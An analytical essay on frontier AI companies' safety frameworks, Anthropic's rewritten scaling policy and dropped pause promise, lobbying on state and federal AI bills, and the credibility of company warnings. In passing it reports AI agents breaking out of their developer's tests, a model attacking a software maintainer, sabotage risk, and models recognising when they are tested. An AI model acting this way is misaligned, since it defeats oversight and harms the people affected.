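*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed only written policies and found larger gaps. It scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

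If the race to the top worked well, companies should have moved closer to that 54%, especially on practices that are easy to copy. Appointing an executive to oversee risk is easy for a large developer, and Anthropic committed to such a post in 2023. Two years later, Stelling and colleagues found no other company that described a similar role in detail, although three mentioned something close to it. They looked at documents, so some companies may have had such an officer without saying so, though disclosing the role would have been even easier than creating it.

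There is no clear sign that the weaker companies are catching up. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's December 2025 announcement, said that the top performers were widening the gap. By July, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The reviewers told all three Chinese companies in the index to publish a full safety framework. By Amodei's own reasoning, Chinese developers limit how far American ones can slow down, so a race to the top that doesn't reach Chinese companies leaves his hardest problem unsolved.

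### Influence and acceleration

Leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field, as Amodei concedes, and these effects can cancel out. Suppose a leader's example lowers the total risk by 10%, and safety research would lower it by 20% for every year before dangerous systems arrive. If the leader also brings those systems half a year closer, the lost research raises the risk by about 12%, which cancels the gain. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much better practices must achieve to make up for even a modest loss of time.

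The tension would be weaker if a company could influence its rivals without leading them. Amodei accepts that it can to some extent, and the record suggests that a close follower can have a lot of influence. OpenAI had the leading model, GPT-4, when Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, yet it soon adopted a similar one. Hassabis's essay brought OpenAI and Anthropic into talks months before the autumn 2026 rankings, in which Google DeepMind trailed both. OpenAI published its prediction data while a Claude model led the rankings, and Anthropic followed.

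Those practices cost little, and rivals might copy an expensive one only from a company that is beating them. A company also needs to be near enough to the front for others to see it as a competitor for staff and customers. But this is an argument for being close behind the leader. To justify taking the lead, a company would have to show that the extra influence from being first outweighs the extra acceleration, and Amodei offers no evidence on this.

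### Copying the race as well

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces its rivals to do both. A company can't easily set an example of care for its rivals without also giving them a reason to compete harder. If Anthropic shows that a developer can publish risk assessments and still sell the best coding tool, its rivals learn that they can publish risk assessments and stay competitive, but also that they need a better coding tool.

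The objection is weaker against a company whose rivals would have raced just as hard without it. But the history of Claude Code and Codex suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have each made the other hurry, at least somewhat.

Mowshowitz also calls Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate". The comparisons support this on loss of control. The highest grade for existential safety was a D+, and reviewers questioned the industry's reliance on inspecting models and their reasoning because "detection is not prevention". Stelling and colleagues found that for loss of control, companies typically described open research questions instead of the safeguards that a framework should specify. Most also scored near zero on plans to identify dangers nobody had thought of yet.

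Weak practices can still be worth spreading. A filter against biological weapons may prevent an attack even if it would do nothing against a superintelligent system. In an intermediate scenario, many such improvements could together provide enough protection. In a pessimistic scenario they could not, because the only adequate practice would be to stop development. A company that did so would have no products to sell and no reason to hire the people who admire it.

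Competition does not easily spread very costly safety measures. Anthropic says that it could introduce its current safeguards alone at reasonable cost, but that the stronger ones it once planned for later models might be impossible without collective action. If so, the race to the top would weaken as models became more dangerous.

### When one company loosens its standard

A leader's influence can also lower standards. Until February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, other developers could point to it as a company that had accepted such a limit. Williams and Freund worry that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the disclosures Anthropic introduced alongside it.

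By July, the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases citing what competitors do. The companies face the same commercial pressure and might have retreated separately, so this doesn't prove that any of them copied another. The same caution applies when several companies tighten their standards after a shared scare, so anyone who counts September's pledges as evidence of good influence should be willing to count these retreats as evidence of bad influence.

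Military work shows a similar pattern. All four companies once banned military uses of their models, and they gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral were already seeking defence contracts, so in this case the companies with stricter rules moved towards those with looser rules.

Safety rules that depend on what competitors do can keep standards low even when nobody wants low ones. As Williams and Freund read Anthropic's earlier policy, strong future safeguards were the default, and the company could lower them if rivals had nothing similar. Now it keeps its existing safeguards but will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. If two evenly matched companies both follow the newer rule, neither has a clear lead, so each waits for the other and neither adopts stronger safeguards, even if both would prefer them. This is a trust game in which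 the players start from the worse equilibrium.

The policy also commits Anthropic to trying seriously to match any competitor's more effective safeguards when the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top and want other companies to promise the same. If they did, one improvement could spread through the industry, but someone would still have to make it first.

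The law can make weak promises attractive too. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A leader that makes detailed commitments has more to violate than a vaguer rival, so it takes on more legal risk. As a remedy, Adler proposes combining the race to the top with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum requirements that apply to every developer.

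### Telling the two races apart

The number of safety frameworks is weak evidence of a race to the top, because a race to the bottom can also produce more safety documents every year. Better evidence would be rivals copying practices that require some sacrifice. One such practice is Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted an equal or longer wait without a law or a new scare prompting them, that would be good evidence for Amodei's theory. If Anthropic dropped its wait because they hadn't done so, its rivals would be influencing it instead.

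How well rivals copy a leader's practices also matters. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI should end in March 2027. OpenAI would then widen the evaluators' access towards what METR has at Anthropic if there is a race to the top, whereas in a race to the bottom Anthropic would narrow METR's access towards OpenAI's terms, perhaps explaining that its competitors reveal less.

When one developer loosens a standard, the response of a company under similar pressure is informative. If the developer abandons a safeguard and its closest rival keeps it, recruits or customers may be giving the rival a reason to do so. If the rival abandons it within months and cites the first company's decision as its reason, there is little doubt that the first decision influenced the second.

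Even a steady rise in standards could leave the world less safe if capability rose faster. A company might double the time it spends examining each model, from two weeks to four, while the time needed for a proper examination grows from one month to six. Every comparison between companies would show an improvement, but the company would have gone from doing about half of the necessary work to doing a sixth.

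## Warning the public while selling the product

Competing companies adopt cheap safeguards more readily than costly ones, so a company that wants every developer to adopt the costly ones has to persuade governments to require them. Safety advocacy means publishing evidence of danger, warning the public and lobbying for binding rules. A company can do one of these while undermining another, such as by warning of extinction in interviews while its lobbyists fight a bill on incident reporting.

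Being at the frontier could make this advocacy more effective, partly because a leading developer has evidence that nobody else has. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that few policymakers would consider strong rules while AI looked like another consumer app. He thinks the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview put the danger beyond doubt. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in gave legislators another example. But in both cases, the company could supply the evidence only because it had built the dangerous system.

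Governments also have to talk to the companies whose models worry them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, fear of cyberattacks led the Trump administration to intervene twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's. In the same few weeks, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulation, and each reached a much larger audience than an academic with the same plan would have.

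People also tend to believe statements that hurt the speaker. American courts usually exclude hearsay, but they admit some statements so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would make them only if they were true. A carmaker that calls its own cars dangerous is more believable than a rival that says the same. An AI company's warnings deserve this extra trust only if they hurt the company.

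### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Many people think the companies' warnings are insincere. They reason that anyone who believed their product might kill everyone would stop making it, and these companies haven't stopped.

The danger could be real even if the companies were insincere, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about lung cancer. Continuing to build AI while warning about it is also weak evidence of insincerity. Someone who believes that others would build it anyway could be terrified and still carry on, so a frightened company and a cynical one might behave the same way.

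Hypocrisy matters more when outsiders have to take a company's word. The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer in its own tests, so people can believe it happened without trusting Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on how fast AI is accelerating the company's research, so the public has to rely partly on Anthropic's honesty about that.

A company that keeps developing AI only because its rivals do should welcome a law that restrains both it and them. Its lobbying is therefore a better test of its sincerity than its failure to stop on its own.

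### Whether fear sells

A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also calling it extraordinarily powerful. Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation published in EconoTimes, suggests further motives for September's calls to slow down. The labs have to earn back enormous sums, good training data is getting harder to find, and a safety pause would be a convenient excuse for a plateau. The last suggestion now looks less plausible, since Claude Fable 5.2 set a record two months later.

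Some warnings probably do help sell the product. A bank told that a model can find flaws in any browser may want to use it before criminals do. But the bank has little reason to want agents that break out of their developer's tests, as OpenAI's did. Warnings about control are therefore harder to explain as advertising than warnings about capability.

Neither kind of warning seems to have bothered investors much. Anthropic sold shares to the public ten weeks after Evan Hubinger, its alignment lead, warned of human extinction. The sale suggests that the warnings did Anthropic little harm, though not that they helped. They therefore carry less weight as statements against its interest.

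Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks a company is as likely to mean its warnings as not. If a sincere company would issue them 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, because they make good publicity, hearing one raises the probability of sincerity only to 60%. If issuing the warning required a sacrifice, and a sincere company would still do it 90% of the time but an insincere one only 5% of the time, the probability would rise to about 95%. Even then, the listener has learned only what the company believes, which may be wrong.

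### What employees said

Hype is a poor explanation for warnings from people who leave. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported that Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to Hopkins. Kanchwala (2026), in *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, reported that Coxon also wanted more coordination between companies and argued that safety decisions should not be made only inside them.

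Coxon anticipated the charge of hype. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If they were exaggerating to sell their products, they would probably sound more frightened in public than in private.

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Coxon's account of the danger while keeping their jobs at Anthropic. Hubinger added that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, an awkward statement for an employee to publish shortly before a stock offering. Axios reported that its journalists had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked".

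This is fairly good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that it is justified, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join a company that promises to put safety first, and they then spend their days with colleagues who agree. Insiders do see unreleased models, but outsiders can't check the insiders' conclusions about them.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

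Regulatory capture happens when the companies that a regulator oversees shape its rules to suit themselves. Safety rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it, because many of the costs of complying are fixed. Audits and monitoring that cost $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million a year and 0.1% at one that earns $20 billion.

When OpenAI asked California for stricter rules in August 2026, Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said that the expense of complying could become a "moat" against smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made the same point a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules, in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

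Open-weight developers could suffer most from regulation. Once they have published a model's weights, they can't obey a rule that requires them to monitor how people use it or to withdraw it after an accident. Limits on chip exports would also hold back Chinese competitors, many of which publish their models' weights.

The companies reply that they want rules to apply only above a threshold. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), who leads OpenAI's policy work, asks Congress to regulate only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and to leave start-ups alone. He adds that frontier safety rules should not become a way of regulating open weights. Amodei would require testing for models above a threshold of computing power. Thresholds protect most small firms, but a newcomer strong enough to threaten Anthropic or OpenAI would cross the threshold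 and face costs that the incumbents had already absorbed.

But a rule can benefit an incumbent and still be necessary, as Kimura himself said of OpenAI's proposals. The cost of certifying airliners keeps most firms from building them, but few passengers would want to abolish certification for that reason. Exempting every open model would also be unsafe, because GLM 5.3 built working attacks on Firefox.

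The design of the regulator matters too. Hassabis wants a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. It would be funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government, and its reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman prefers an international forum like the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block releases from the start. A body funded by the industry seems the easiest to capture, but public agencies can be captured too. Before the Boeing 737 Max crashes, the FAA had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees.

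### The money, and who can overrule it

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. By the end of the first day, the market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Two of its suppliers invested, Google about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Google therefore profits when Anthropic does well, even though the two companies compete.

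With this much money at stake, people can reach convenient conclusions without lying. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. It doesn't make everything an insider says equally suspect, because the money pulls in a particular direction. An employee with shares has a reason to think the danger small, so if she is frightened anyway, her fear deserves more weight. She also has a reason to think that the best remedy is a careful company that keeps building, so that belief deserves less. (People do like to think their work is important, which could lead them to overestimate what AI can do.)

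Anthropic's legal structure is supposed to offset some of this pressure. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), some investors might value the shares less because the company is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the founders control the other three seats because they have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

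Outside investors therefore can't vote the company into putting profit first. But the arrangement protects against the founders' own interest in the share price only if the trustees stand up to them, and the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was "a gamble of sorts on the character" of a few people. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, and calls it opaque. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that management refer questions such as releasing a dangerous model to the board.

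A safety committee of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the initial decision, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

OpenAI's directors used their formal power to fire Altman in November 2023. Employees and investors revolted, Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than fears about safety, had caused the firing. Directors who tried to stop a profitable model for safety reasons could expect at least as much resistance.

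### What the companies did about actual bills

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) and the online essay *AI companies' policy advocacy* (2025) record the companies' positions up to 2025. The table adds the companies' later statements. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
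| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Asked for changes, then gave hedged approval | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Supported | Asked for another way to comply, then for a stricter law in 2026 | Its trade group TechNet opposed |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Says it helped to pass it, though its policy chief had criticised it | Says it has supported it | Trade groups that represent it opposed |
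| Preemption, 2025 | Opposed | Supported | Supported |
| Federal rules, 2026 | Outside testing, and government power to block a model | Mandatory testing and incident reports | Industry-funded body, voluntary at first |

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the state bills, and its most controversial provision would have made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Anthropic helped shape the final version, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this". The Future of Life Institute describes this position as cautious support, the essay describes it as neutrality, and Amodei remembers having "mixed feelings". He feared that rigid early rules would make companies spend most of their effort on requirements that turned out not to matter, as he says had happened with Anthropic's own policy. Newsom vetoed the bill. Elon Musk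 had endorsed it, although his company xAI has since received some of the worst safety grades in the industry.

SB 53, its milder successor, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Before passing it, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also replaced a requirement to publish risk assessments of models used internally with one for confidential summaries. That change looks unwise after a year in which the worst incidents happened before release. Anthropic supported the weakened bill, but TechNet still opposed it, arguing that disclosure could expose trade secrets or security flaws.

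The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having no public position on California's SB 53, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against the bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Newsom, on OpenAI's behalf, to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to federal testing and announced that it would sign the European code, so under its own proposal it would have satisfied California's law without doing anything more.

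A year later, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring and stronger security during training and testing. Changing one's mind after an accident like that is reasonable. But in his September 2026 essay, Lehane lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported" without mentioning the earlier lobbying, though he does admit that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills it now backs.

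After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, technology lobbyists took advantage of the long period in which the governor can negotiate changes, and a late deal postponed the law's start to January 2027, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had concentrated their lobbying in the state on bills like this one.

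On preemption, Anthropic preferred federal rules but opposed banning state laws without federal rules in place. OpenAI now praises state laws as a route to a national standard and calls this "reverse federalism". *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, meanwhile helps fund a political group that wants to override those laws. The group, Leading the Future, started with at least $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and his wife, and others, according to the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies. *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and Anthropic $1.6 million. At that rate, OpenAI would need 25 years to spend $100 million.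 Brockman's donations aren't company policy, but they may well influence a legislator up for re-election more than Lehane's essay does.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal compromise that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) found that some of the congressional staff drafting federal AI legislation had taken an industry-funded trip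 to Austin to meet Google and other companies that wanted preemption. By late November, the industry had lost a fight over preemption in the Senate and Congress was considering a federal minimum, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

Anthropic's lobbying has matched its warnings most closely of the three companies, though it hedged on the one state bill that would have constrained it most. OpenAI and Google mainly resisted rules in 2024 and 2025. Their conduct in those years fits a simple kind of self-interest, in which a company talks about danger in general but opposes particular limits on itself. It doesn't fit the more complicated theory that the companies issue warnings to obtain regulation.

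### What would make a warning credible

A credible warning should require a sacrifice that an insincere company would refuse to make. OpenAI says its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it accepted them after an accident that would have forced almost any company to act. A sacrifice made before an accident would be stronger evidence of its beliefs. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models comes closer, because the government would probably use that power first on the most capable models, which Anthropic often makes. That sacrifice remains hypothetical until Congress passes such a law.

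Specific demands are also more credible than general ones, because others can check whether the company still supports them when they become inconvenient. Amodei names the four risks that outside testers should examine: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Lehane asks for "shared safety bars" that determine when development should slow or stop, but doesn't say where to set them. He does endorse four California bills by name, but all four had already passed the legislature. OpenAI therefore gave up little by supporting them, although Newsom could still have vetoed them.

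What companies do in private is the hardest part to check. Coxon says that senior people are more afraid in private than in public. *AI companies' policy advocacy*, written a year earlier, gives its author's impression that the companies are more hostile to regulation in private than in public. Both could be true of the same people, in which case their warnings would be sincere, but their lobbyists would be making it harder for anyone to act on those warnings.

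The companies could settle some of this by publishing every letter that they and their trade groups send to legislators, and by leaving groups that oppose the rules the companies claim to want. Neither step would delay their models. Brockman could also ask Leading the Future to stop trying to override the state laws that OpenAI says it supports.

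## Slowing down alone: promises to stop and the delays of 2026

The most obvious sacrifice a frontier developer can make for safety is time. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give some up under certain conditions. In the second half of 2026, both slowed parts of their work without any agreement that rivals would do the same, though these delays had little to do with the promises.

### Promises with and without conditions

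None of the main American developers has made an unconditional promise to stop, one that would hold regardless of what its models can do or what its rivals are doing. OpenAI came closest in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI asked for nothing in return, but the promise would typically apply only if the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

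OpenAI also decides for itself which rivals qualify. It has kept competing with Anthropic even when Claude models led the rankings. It could say that Anthropic isn't close enough to AGI or doesn't share its values, and nobody could prove that OpenAI had broken its promise.

A capability-triggered promise takes effect once a model can do a specified thing. Anthropic built its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on such promises. If a model knew enough biology to help someone make a weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". That commitment implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

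Such a promise requires someone to establish that a model has crossed the line. Anthropic found this harder than it expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended.

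A competitor-contingent promise binds a company only if its rivals are in a certain position or show similar restraint. Anthropic adopted such promises in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable, with an escape clause | It promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
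| Safeguards already in use (ASL-3) | Anthropic promised them for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons | It keeps them whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft of model weights by states | Anthropic planned it for later models but never clearly defined it | It recommends this to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Anthropic had to show that it had reduced the risks once a model could replace a junior researcher | The threshold is higher, and the matching safety argument is an industry recommendation |
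| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI research | Radiological and nuclear weapons are gone, and sabotage by AI systems is new |
| Oversight | A responsible officer, a channel for staff complaints | Both remain, along with a yearly outside check that Anthropic followed its procedures |
| Publication | Reports on individual models | Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

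Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research at an awkward moment. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder. Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with a new one that applies to an AI able to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic still faced some scrutiny, because it had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, but it no longer had to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

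Risk Reports are meant to replace some of the lost assurance. Anthropic must use them to assess the total risk from its models, including powerful ones it uses only internally, and to explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar dangers anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that it is "very unlikely" that severe misalignment runs through a model's behaviour unnoticed. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In a pessimistic world, this could undermine the conclusion.

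The Roadmap sets public goals that are explicitly non-binding. One was to build an internal method that could break Claude's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders in Anthropic's bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This suggests that Anthropic takes the goals seriously, though it also chose them to be achievable.

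### When the new policy requires a delay

The appendix on competitors to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could double the pace of AI progress. It requires Anthropic to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
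- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic is free of the promise about having a lead if a competitor is just behind it, and of the promise about matching the others if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic has therefore promised to wait mainly when waiting would put it at little disadvantage.

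The appendix also shifts the burden of proof by requiring Anthropic to delay only on "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. Doubt about them therefore counts in favour of going ahead, whereas doubt about safety counts against it under the precautionary default. These companies keep their most capable models secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

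Several revisions followed. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. It also specified that the threshold for AI research means doubling the pace of progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for management to choose friendly ones. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic lists version 3.4, effective from 8 July, as current.

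### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained the rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, which means it dropped the promise before keeping it would have required a pause.

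This is the replacement argument written into company policy, and it has the same weakness, because the company that estimates what its rivals would do also benefits from the conclusion. One critic in the online discussion of version 3.0 also objected that whether a developer is careful depends on what it does, so a careful company that speeds up to match a careless one is no longer careful. There would then be two fast developers and less reason to prefer either.

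Anthropic's practical reasons are stronger. RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and Anthropic points out that RAND considers this level "currently not possible". If keeping the old promise required something similar, the company would have had to pause for years or define the safeguards so loosely that it could claim to have them. The old policy also gave staff a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome requirements. If a company can admit to danger without having to stop, its reports may be more honest, but it's possible that nobody will reduce the danger they describe.

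### Was it a broken promise?

Dawn (2026) described the February change as walking back a key safety pledge. Critics in the online discussion went further, arguing that a promise the company can revise at will was never a commitment. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew tie him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Another wrote that people had relied on the promise, including in career decisions. Critics accepted that Anthropic would adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but regarded the promise to pause as the core of the policy.

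Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, answered that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. In 2023 he had helped METR develop the idea of such policies. They were supposed to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and spread agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for the case in which careless developers rushed ahead. Karnofsky wishes the first policy hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral promise, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. But he said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had relied on it. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one critic complained that hardly anyone in the discussion had mentioned his financial interest.)

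Which side the wording supports depends on the date. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that ordinary competition would not release Anthropic from its promise. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. From then on, the promise depended in principle on what competitors did, but many people seem not to have noticed, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

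Karnofsky's account of his own aims holds up fairly well, and his main critic largely accepted that he had been consistent. But his account doesn't address the complaint about what other employees told people. A company is responsible for an impression its staff repeatedly create, even if the person who designed the policy never believed it.

The promise had some effect. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. In May 2025 it applied the precautionary default by switching on the safeguards without proof that its models were dangerous. Karnofsky believes the company would not have protected its models so well without something like the policy. The promise worked while it was fairly easy to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before keeping it could require major sacrifices.

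The rules for changing the policy help explain why the promise was so easy to withdraw. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The promise would have been stronger if Anthropic had needed to give a year's notice before weakening it, or to get the trust's consent. METR had proposed that a company using an escape clause tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Under a milder rule in Version 3.0, Anthropic must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms.

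Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the change, but they came to prefer an open retreat to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. They had already doubted that it would ever pause. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, which Amodei did later in the year.

### The other companies' exits

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written similar exceptions into their frameworks. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's February 2025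 framework is looser. It recommends safeguards for the whole industry and says the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

A company that uses one of these clauses to loosen its safeguards becomes a less careful competitor, which may give the next company grounds to use its own clause. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's would slow this process, since each reduction would have to be smaller than the last company's. Google DeepMind's clause has no such limit.

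### Whether a lone pause only changes who leads

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for a way to pause AI development that every developer could verify, and said the company expected to join such a pause. It said one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change which lab is in front without starting the wider deliberation the world needs.

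A developer that pauses alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead, unless the pause also changes how fast the others work. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of the next developer and both advance at the same speed. If the leader stops, the frontier stands still for two months until the follower catches up, then advances at the follower's pace. From then on, the world's best model is two months behind where it would have been, whether the leader stops for three months or permanently. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch AI's index, so a pause by either would hardly have delayed the frontier.

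Rivals might speed up or slow down in response, though. They could hire the paused company's staff and win its customers, which would help them go faster. But they would also have less reason to rush and fewer new ideas to copy.

The argument also treats a short pause as equivalent to leaving the race. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it and 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. Leaving the race would lower it to 60%. But suppose a six-week delay lowers Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 45%. The overall chance then falls to 69%. If Anthropic uses those weeks to raise its own chance of success from 80% to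 just over 82%, the overall chance returns to 70%.

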